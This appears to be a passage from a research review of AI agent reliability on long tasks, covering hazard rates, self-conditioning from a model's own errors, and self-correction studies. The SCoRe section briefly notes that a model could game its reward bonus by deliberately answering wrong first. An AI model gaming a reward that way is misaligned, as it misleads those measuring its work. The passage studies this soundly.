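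The size of the effect favors this second reading. Taken literally, the estimate for GPT-5 implies that the hazard grows almost fivefold each time the agent gets twice as far into a task. Accumulated errors alone could hardly produce so steep a rise, although at the upper end of the interval the hazard would grow by a more believable 80% per doubling.

### Tasks an agent always, sometimes or never solves

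The factors are so low because an agent's runs of the same task tend to have the same result. METR reported that, on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always solved a third and never solved another third. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs would have had the same result on only 3% of tasks. Across models and task lengths, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that all runs had the same result in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if success had depended only on task length.

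Suppose that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the remaining third of tasks. One run then succeeds on 50% of all tasks, two runs both succeed on 42%, and six runs all succeed on 34%. If every task were a coin toss, the last two figures would be 25% and under 2%. On a log-logistic curve with a β of 1, success drops from 50% to 42% when tasks become 1.4 times as long. This is well short of the doubling that a constant hazard requires, so the split into always, sometimes and never is enough by itself to make the hazard look as if it rises. A model that has some skills and lacks others, and needs more skills for longer tasks, would produce the same result.

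But six runs can't establish that an agent will always succeed, because an agent with a 90% chance of completing a task has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore recommends treating a task's estimated success probability and the precision of that estimate as separate results. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" solved probably have a failure rate high enough to matter to anyone who relies on the agent every day.

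### Succeeding every time

For many uses, an agent that succeeds on most attempts isn't good enough, so developers of agent tests have begun to report how often an agent succeeds in all of several runs. According to *Beyond pass@1*, this measure comes from τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer requests. GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs. If every task had the same 61% chance of success in each run, and the runs were independent, it would have solved only 2% in all eight.

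Newer tests show the same gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, agents solve two to three times as many tasks in at least one of three runs as they do in all three. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, with three runs each. In about 31% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash had almost the same overall success rate (58.9% and 59.4%), but qwen3.7-max succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks, compared with 42.5% for gemini-3.5-flash. An average success rate, and so a time horizon, can't distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of its tasks from one that has a 50% chance of solving each task.

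Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on a METR task four times in a row. On average, it was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have a horizon of about five hours for four successes in a row. Under the half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard, that horizon would be three hours, since the agent would face the same risk four times. The actual reduction is smaller because agents' failures are concentrated on particular tasks.

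### Self-correction and the failure rate

The good fit of a constant hazard doesn't imply that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes, although Ord's 2025 paper suggested it was a sign of this. A run fails when the agent makes an error and doesn't repair it, so the hazard depends on both the error rate and the repair rate. An agent that makes a serious error in 10% of hours and repairs half of those errors has the same 5% hourly hazard as one that makes serious errors in 5% of hours and repairs none. Both have a half-life of about 13.5 hours and the same success curve. For the same reason, the drop in hazard as models improved could have come from fewer errors, better repair or both.

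If the shape of the success curve could be trusted, it would show whether failure becomes more or less likely as a run goes on. But it wouldn't show whether agents can correct themselves. The risk of failure might fall only because agents often misread their instructions at the start. It could also rise in agents that do correct themselves, since an error becomes harder to repair once later work depends on it.

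The answer also depends on which step counts as the point of failure. It could be the step where the error enters, the step where it becomes visible, or the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided the failure. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, errors typically entered early and became visible late. In 37 of 88 runs, the step that human annotators had marked as decisive came after the step identified as the error's origin in Wang and colleagues' annotation.

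Repeated runs show more than success curves do about how much self-correction could add. An agent that solves a task in some runs but not others has the necessary skills, and might have succeeded in the failed runs if it had caught a slip. *AeroCopilotBench* gives direct evidence of such slips. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in another of the same model's runs of that task.

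If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the middle third of two-hour tasks, repairing every slip of this kind would raise its overall success on two-hour tasks from about 50% to 67%. Any further gain would require solving tasks that GPT-5 failed in every run, either because it lacked a skill or because it repeated a bad plan that meta-level correction could have fixed.

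## Experiments that make the same task longer

METR's long tasks may need harder ideas than its short ones, so an agent that fails an eight-hour task may not have failed because of the task's length. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking a model to repeat one easy step 10, 100 and then 1,000 times. If the last step is no harder than the first, any extra failures come from the length. Zhao concludes that only experiments on the same task at several lengths can show whether the hazard rises during a task.

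The experimenter also knows the right answer at every step, so they can measure the error rate directly instead of inferring it from final results. They can even plant a wrong answer partway through a run and observe what the model does next.

### Keeping a running total

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, which distinguishes planning (deciding which steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). In earlier experiments, other researchers had lengthened puzzles until models failed, but the models had followed the right plan for many steps first. The researchers concluded that the models couldn't really reason, though the models might only have made mistakes in execution. To test execution alone, the experiment gave models both the plan and all the knowledge they needed.

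Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter English words. In each turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57. The models had to reply with only the total, without written reasoning. The researchers ran 100 samples on each of seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

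They scored the results in two ways. *Task accuracy* is the share of samples with no mistake so far. *Turn accuracy* is the share in which the latest addition is right given the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An error lowers task accuracy from that turn onward, but lowers turn accuracy only at the turn where the model makes it.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its samples. It started out nearly perfect, and turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, although a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would have produced the same result. Larger models lasted for many more turns, even though the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

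Each step combined a lookup and an addition, and accuracy stayed close to perfect when the researchers asked only for lookups or only for the sum of two given numbers. It declined slowly when they supplied the numbers but asked for a running total, and fastest when the models also had to look the numbers up. The main difficulty was keeping track of a changing total, particularly while looking things up. A few errors were only in formatting, as Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote out a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" when the instructions allowed only the total.

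### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's accuracy on each turn could fall because the context gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were the same length and differed only in how many errors they contained.

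With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. This effect shrank as models got larger, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. But planted errors made even these models less accurate, and more errors in the history lowered their accuracy further. Making the models larger therefore did not remove *self-conditioning*, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors.

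Ordinary runs can't show that one error causes another. Rahman and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to take a wrong step right after another wrong step, but both steps might have belonged to a difficult part of the task. In the running-total experiment, the researchers planted the errors and chose how many the history contained, so the planted errors themselves must have made later errors more likely.

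It is less certain why earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Models learn mainly by predicting how a text continues, and after a history full of mistakes, another mistake is a plausible continuation. The same tendency to continue a pattern is useful when a model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

Deleting the older turns helped Gemma3 12B keep a correct total for longer. Deleting them suits a running total because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. Instructions to recheck the total each time had mixed results.

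### Models that reason before answering

Qwen3 models didn't self-condition in thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Gemma3 models instructed to think step by step were still less accurate when the history contained planted errors.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* offers two possible reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards thinking models for correct answers rather than likely continuations of the text. The software also deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, which may weaken the influence of those turns. The researchers noticed that the models' reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers. A model doesn't need those answers in this task because every word is still in its context and it can recalculate the total from scratch.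 An agent whose earlier mistake has changed a file or a database can't start over this way, so it may not recover from its errors as easily.

Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. The researchers supplied many words at once and searched for the largest number of words for which a model still gave the right total at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, not even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle more than six words. The table shows the 2025 results for four models that reasoned first. The last column uses the simple length formula, which assumes independent errors and no repairs.

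| Model | Words added in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Only the final total counted, so a model that made a mistake but corrected it while reasoning still passed. GPT-5 could therefore have led by making fewer mistakes, correcting more of them, or both.

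### Declines steeper than a constant error rate predicts

If the error rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* tested this on three tasks, without letting the models use tools. In the simplest task, a model replaces every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet. With the alphabet A to D, ADBAA becomes BACBB. The other tasks were adding two long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. An answer counted as correct only if all of it was right.

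A constant error rate did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. With a constant error rate, a model that succeeds 50% of the time at one length would succeed 71% of the time at half that length and 35% of the time at 1.5 times that length. On the steepest fitted curve, those figures are 89% and 5%.

A mixture of easy and hard strings can't explain this, because mixing them flattens the success curve, as in Zhao's analysis of METR's data. The evidence against a constant error rate is therefore much stronger here than in METR's data. But the researchers scored each string as a whole, so their curves don't show whether errors become more frequent towards the end or whether a longer string makes every letter harder.

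They also split long strings into pieces and had the model process each piece separately. On the quantum-mechanics task, this raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time from about 80 symbols to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. With a constant error rate, splitting would not have helped, because the model would still have had to get the same number of symbols right. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, lost part of the benefit when it put the pieces back together. Even when it got every piece right, it combined them correctly only 82% of the time with two pieces and 76% with three.

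Mittal found that the pⁿ formula usually fitted best, but neither alternative in that comparison resembles the gradual steepening seen in the letter task. Accuracy per step fell during Mittal's long runs, so the formula would probably overestimate success on much longer tasks of the same kind.

### Too much context or lost information

A success rate for the whole task also doesn't show which part of the work goes wrong. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts separately. In each of 20 runs, Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records without reasoning. It had to number each record, copy its code, add two integers, and report any code that had appeared before.

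The model numbered all 8,000 records correctly, and its copying and adding got at most slightly worse. Errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. Duplicates that came 5 or 40 records after the original were no harder to recognize late in a run than early. The extra errors came from duplicates that came 150 or more records after the original, which could occur only late in a run, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. There were 39 of these false reports among 3,740 new codes in the second half, compared with one among 3,860 in the first.

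So the later steps were harder because there was more to remember, even though the instructions never changed. This limits the basic idea of the design, because repeating a step doesn't guarantee that it stays equally difficult. Self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain the whole rise in errors either. Errors in recognizing duplicates still became more common when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake in the history, although that comparison includes only five late errors on each of two computers.

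Serval then inserted irrelevant text before every record. The numbering now failed in all 20 runs, although the text made the prompt only 14% longer at step 100. Prompts without the text grew far longer than that by the end of a run and caused no numbering errors, so context length alone can't explain the failures. Adding a list of the codes seen so far reduced errors in recognizing duplicates but also broke the numbering in every run. Developers who add notes or search results to an agent's context would therefore benefit from also testing abilities that the additions aren't meant to improve.

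In another test, Serval added ten to one record number in the history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, which made every later number wrong too. This is a different problem from self-conditioning. Each new number was correct relative to the one before, so turn accuracy, as defined in the running-total experiment, would have stayed perfect.

The model corrected its numbering within two steps in every run when Serval stated the correct count before each later record. These reminders also prevented numbering errors when the irrelevant text was present. Over 200 steps, errors occurred in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 when Serval added neutral words of the same length as the reminder, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Eight of 15 runs then stayed correct for at least five steps, but four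 of those eight later went wrong again. The reminders came from software that had the true count, so these repairs depended on external feedback.

Mittal varied the context while keeping the number of operations the same. The tasks were to maintain several account balances, to follow one variable among distractions, and to apply a series of edits to a short string. Each doubling in the number of operations reduced the odds of success by 36% with the full history available and by 50% with a shortened history. Putting all the operations into a single message lowered success overall, but success did not fall any faster as tasks got longer. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, and that cutting the context to save money is likely to backfire.

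That conclusion is too general, because deleting old turns helped in the running-total experiment. The results are compatible if the effect of deleting text depends on whether the model still needs it. Old turns are useless for a running total, but they may well help a model check an account balance. Mittal's shortened version passed the current state forward, so missing information may not be the full explanation. If that state was already wrong, it would have been harder to correct without the earlier messages.

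The experiments suggest that length by itself is the least important of the proposed causes, at least for large models over about 100 simple turns. A model's own errors clearly harm its performance when it answers without reasoning. The most widespread problem is losing track of information that later steps depend on, and these results don't suggest that a larger context window would solve it.

### Longer tasks with tools, websites and robots

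In Mittal's fourth task, the agent had to use tools to follow a hidden chain of links, and it could discover each link only by inspecting the one before. The table shows how often four of the nine models reached the end.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
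| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

The first three models would have looked nearly flawless on a test that stopped at four steps. The exact percentages deserve little weight because each appears to come from only 15 runs. Part of the decline came from replies that the software couldn't read as valid actions, rather than from failures to follow the chain. Such replies appeared in 21% of runs across the four tasks and became more common as tasks got longer.

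In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened more realistic tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They either inserted extra steps that the agent couldn't skip or combined several tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both became much less successful in all four areas as the tasks grew longer. Success on websites collapsed after small extensions, while success on operating-system and database tasks held up through larger ones.

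The robot tasks had one of the steepest declines. The table gives average success over three runs at four increasing lengths.

| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% |
| Second | 41% | 26% |
| Third | 26% | 11% |
| Longest | 7% | 4% |

Simple compounding can't produce such a drop. If each job independently had a 93% chance of success, it would take about 12 jobs to bring the overall rate down to 41%, and the tasks had grown by much less than that. Combining jobs evidently creates new difficulties. For example, an arm stacking one cube can knock over another.

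The robot results provide little evidence about self-correction, however, because the model had to write its complete list of commands before either arm moved. If an arm dropped a cube, the model could not notice and pick it up. An agent that could watch the arms and change its plan might do considerably better.

HORIZON's website and operating-system results probably exaggerate the first part of the decline for GPT-5-mini. The researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in an initial run, and some of those successes were presumably lucky, so its success rate would have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even if the tasks had stayed the same length. The combined tasks also aren't long in METR's sense, since they bundle separate jobs.

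### How far the results carry over to open-ended work

The 2025 results suggest that a model's reliability per step depends on the task, so a simple test can't predict how it would do on other long tasks. The table compares the running-total results with results on two tasks from *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*.

| Model | Words in a running total (80% success) | Letters replaced (50% success) | Digits in an addition (50% success) |
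|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 167 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 16 | 244 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 21 | 344 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks lowest in the first column but highest in the last. Different settings may explain some of the changes in rank, since Claude probably answered without extended reasoning in the second study. Even so, it would be hard to use a model's performance on running totals to predict how well it adds long numbers, let alone how well it debugs a complex system.

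*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes progress on its task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. "Necessary" seems too strong for the arithmetic itself, since an agent with a code interpreter can add 2,000 numbers without a mistake. But an agent can't so easily hand over to a tool the job of tracking what it has already tried, which instructions still apply and which of its earlier conclusions were wrong. The experiments are relevant to real work to the extent that models fail at this tracking in the same way that they fail at keeping a running total.

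There is some evidence that agents' earlier mistakes also lead to further mistakes in agent benchmarks. The running-total paper examined descriptions of failed runs from three benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. It found this pattern, which resembles self-conditioning, in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). Similarly, in one of HORIZON's web runs, the agent found the order total it had been asked for, left the page without reporting it, and repeated the detour until it ran out of steps. But nobody planted the errors in these runs, so an agent might have repeated itself because it had no better idea, and not because its earlier mistakes had influenced it.

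Open-ended work also differs from these experiments in ways that could make their results too pessimistic. A programmer can often reach the same goal by several routes, and broken code often produces an error message, whereas a running total has only one right answer at every turn and nothing flags a wrong one. The results could also be too optimistic, because the experiments supplied the plan or kept it simple, while an agent on a real project has to find a plan and notice when it stops working. The step counts therefore can't be converted into hours of human work.

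The experiments are also out of date. Even those published in the second half of 2026 used older models. Serval tested Qwen3, and the newest model in Mittal's study was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, the strongest model in any of these tests, had a much shorter time horizon than the leading models of November 2026, which would probably keep a running total for much longer. The results for models that answer without reasoning are particularly weak evidence about these newer models, because reasoning removed self-conditioning in the one model family where the researchers tested it with planted errors.

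## Experiments on whether models find and fix their own mistakes

In the running-total experiment, a model's earlier errors led to more errors. Other researchers have tested whether models can fix their own mistakes. Such a test has to count both the wrong answers a model corrects and the right answers it makes wrong, because a model that changes many answers will fix some by luck.

### Early negative results

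The best-known tests date from 2023 and used models that are now several generations old. The table shows how accuracy changed after up to two rounds of review in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | grade-school math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
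| GPT-4 | grade-school math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 | grade-school math | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the math problems. When it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The common-sense questions were multiple choice with plausible wrong options, and asking the model to review its answer may have pushed it towards another option.

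When the answer key was used to decide when GPT-3.5 should stop revising its answers, its score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7% instead of falling, partly because each further attempt gave the model another chance to guess.

A poor first prompt can also make self-correction look useful. Madaan and colleagues asked a model to write text containing a set of given words, and reported that self-correction raised its score from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues explained the requirement more clearly in the first prompt. First attempts then scored 82%, and revision lowered the score to 75%.

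In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles from Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one, the model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" from the list at the fourth step. People without special expertise almost always agreed on where the mistake was. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 53% of the time.

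Tyen and colleagues then had PaLM 2 redo its solutions from the step with the mistake. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18 to 44% of the wrong answers and made 0 to 11% of the right answers wrong. Redoing the work from a random step corrected 5 to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7 to 16% of the right ones wrong. Knowing where the mistake was helped, although part of the improvement came from trying again.

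A review by Kamoi and colleagues, which covers papers up to May 2024, explains much of the conflict between early results. It found no convincing case of a model improving its answers to general tasks through prompting alone. Models revised well when given reliable feedback, but they usually couldn't produce it themselves. Correction worked when a tool such as a code interpreter supplied the feedback, or when developers trained the model for it, often on more than 100,000 examples. It also worked when an answer was much easier to check than to produce, such as a list of politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

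### Training a model to correct itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to correct itself using only its own attempts. In their method, SCoRe, the model attempts a problem, is told to fix any errors without being told whether its answer was right, and tries again. During training, a program checks the answers against an answer key, but the model gets no such help afterwards. In one example, the problem came down to finding the remainder when 192 is divided by 7. The model first answered 1, then simplified the multiplication on its second attempt and correctly answered 3.

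Simpler kinds of training had failed. A model trained on examples of successful corrections got better at fixing the kinds of mistakes it had made before training, but not the ones it made afterward. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to *behavior collapse*, in which the model gives its best answer on the first attempt and then hardly changes it. On the training problems, this can earn as much reward as learning to correct mistakes.

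SCoRe has two stages to prevent the collapse. The first stage rewards only the second answer, and a penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore has to earn its reward by improving on its first answer. In the second stage both answers count, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (second score − first score)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, fixing a wrong answer adds two points and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts two. A wrong answer followed by a right one then scores three points in total, while two right answers score only two, so the model could in principle score higher by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. The results show little sign of this, since first answers became more accurate in math and only slightly less accurate in code.

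| Model and task | First attempt | Second attempt | Problems repaired | Problems spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, math, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, math, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, code, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, code, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

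Before training, the model's second attempt at math problems lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. In code, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers. Training without the bonus reduced the second attempt's gain in math from 4.4 points to 2.6, and training without the first stage reduced it to 2.2.

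Kamoi and colleagues had complained that researchers rarely compared self-correction with other uses of the same computing power. SCoRe did well in such a comparison. A majority vote among 32 independent answers raised math accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 answers, each revised once by the model, raised it by 10.5 points.

### Checking during long reasoning

Reasoning models can correct themselves before they give an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how this behavior grew in R1-Zero, a model that the company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. The model had to write out its reasoning before its answer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward came from simple rules that checked, for example, whether the answer matched the key, whether the code ran correctly and whether the format was right. Nobody gave the model examples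 of how to check its work, but it increasingly re-examined its steps and tried alternatives. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly rose.

Rewarding only the result can encourage checking because a solution that goes wrong, backtracks and ends correctly gets the same reward as a flawless one. A solution with the same mistake and no backtracking usually gets no reward for accuracy. If checking rescues enough solutions, training strengthens the habit. This doesn't always happen, as the collapse that Kumar and colleagues observed shows. One possible reason for the difference is that R1-Zero could reconsider a step before committing to a complete answer.

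*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek's base model wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" even before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, the model after that training, wrote them more often, so the training probably amplified an existing behavior. R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained these phrases.

Much of what looks like self-correction only confirms an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) tracked the successive answers that eight reasoning models considered while working on math problems. Final accuracy depended mostly on the first of these answers, and the models reconsidered more often on easy problems than on hard ones. This method misses any mistake a model fixes before its first answer, so it probably understates how much models correct themselves.

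Models sometimes correct a mistake without writing the correction down, so counting corrections in the text can miss most of them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of R1 models on grade-school math problems. The models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55 to 78% of cases, they gave the right final answer even though the error remained in their reasoning. Further tests indicated that they had neither memorized the answers nor ignored the faulty reasoning.

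### Errors that models miss in their own output

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it fails to apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same false statement, such as "1 + 1 is 3," either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue.

Tsui defines the *blind spot* as the proportion by which accuracy drops when the error is the model's own:

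blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of reaching the right answer falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the error came from the user, but in 20% when the error was its own, would have a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. These models often knew enough to correct the error but continued as if it were true, which may also contribute to self-conditioning.

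The cause seems to lie largely in the training data. In five ordinary sets of training examples, most answers contained no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two sets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from the set with 30, and the model's blind spot shrank by 76%. The model got better at correcting math errors even though more than 98% of the examples were not about math.

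Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning they handled errors better when the errors were in their own replies. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the other models' blind spot by 89% without any training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, close to DeepSeek-R1's 91%.

Every item in the benchmark contains an error, however, so the results don't show whether "Wait" would lead models to change correct answers. It might do harm on ordinary questions, as requests for a review did in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Planted errors also exaggerate the problem. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8%. The models had the knowledge to fix at least that share of these errors, but they may often have missed the rest because they didn't know the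 right answer.

### Repairs and spoiled answers in newer models

More recent results are better, especially where a model can easily check its answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models several kinds of problems and had them revise their answers without outside help. In the logic problems, a model had to set each variable in a formula to true or false so that the whole formula was true. Such an assignment can be hard to find but is easy to check by filling in the values.

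The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Google models. "Repaired" is the share of initially wrong answers that became right, and "spoiled" is the share of initially right answers that became wrong.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before and after | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% to 94% | 74% | 0% |
| Logic formulas | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97% to 100% | 100% | 0% |
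| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% to 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84% to 85% | 25% | 3% |
| Expert exam, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% to 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Expert exam, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% to 35% | 16% | 27% |

Self-correction clearly works on the logic formulas. On the expert exam, Haiku's accuracy rose slightly even though it abandoned 77% of its right answers. It had few right answers to lose and many wrong ones to change, so this looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes. On the hard reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview changed very few right answers to wrong ones but gained little. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning, which leaves less for a second attempt to fix.

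Language models also rated how easy it was to check answers in each category of the hard reasoning questions. The gain from revision tended to be larger in categories rated easier to check. In a word game that requires inventing a clue, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Results are less favorable for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 of them. Revising their answers lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a text, for 10 of 28 on grade-school math and for 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

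As the correction formula predicts, revision can hurt a model whose first answers are mostly right. On the questions about a text, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Because 89% of its first answers were right, it corrected 122 answers but made 159 wrong. At these rates, revision would help only if fewer than about 87% of first answers were right. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller reasoning model, got 80% of its first math answers right. It then corrected 48% of its wrong answers and made 4.2% of its right ones wrong, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 points.

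The wording of the request also mattered. Of five instructions tested on the questions about a text, a neutral one did the least harm, and more forceful requests to change the answer turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Zhang also trained small programs to predict from a model's first response, including its confidence, whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising only those the program recommended raised it to 86%. But for Qwen3-Coder on causal reasoning, the program blocked the useful revisions, and accuracy stayed at 56% instead of rising to 84%.

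Some apparent repairs only make an answer readable to the scoring program. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated these from changes in content and found that, in small and medium-sized models, formatting explained almost all of the variation in the measured benefit of self-correction. Formatting may also account for part of the largest math gain that Zhang highlights, in which Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 43% as it repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones.

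Comparing repair rates between models can also mislead. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models repaired 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger one did. Chen and colleagues report 26.8% for GPT-3.5, which started at 66% accuracy, and 16.7% for the strongest model, which started at 94%. This is probably because the strongest model had already avoided the easy errors, so its remaining ones were harder to fix. On the logic formulas that Stav and colleagues used, however, the strongest model repaired the largest share.

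### Recovery in agents

Agents can also use the results of their actions to notice and repair mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, researchers and language models identified 1,403 errors that agents made in computer and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%. On the computer tasks, recovery rates for three models ranged from 46% to 66%. GPT-5 recovered from about a third of its errors on the web tasks, but this may be an underestimate because the records of those runs lacked screenshots.

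In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent gave no clear sign of having noticed the error. An agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and then choose the right product without recognizing that it was stuck. Such a repair counts towards success even though it doesn't require the agent to detect the error.

*ReflectPO* (2026) tested a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on conversations that require several tool calls, and it did far worse. The model later recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps and fixed every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained errors. A language model judged the errors and recoveries. The tasks and methods differ too much to attribute the whole gap to model size.

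Recovery rates like these don't count correct work that an agent later ruins. *Termination Lag* (2026) examined this in coding agents by checking when their code first became correct. In its main tests, a median of 35 to 60% of the steps in a solved run came after that point. The agents spent most of those steps on checking and exploration, but later edits sometimes broke the correct code.

### Time horizons without written reasoning

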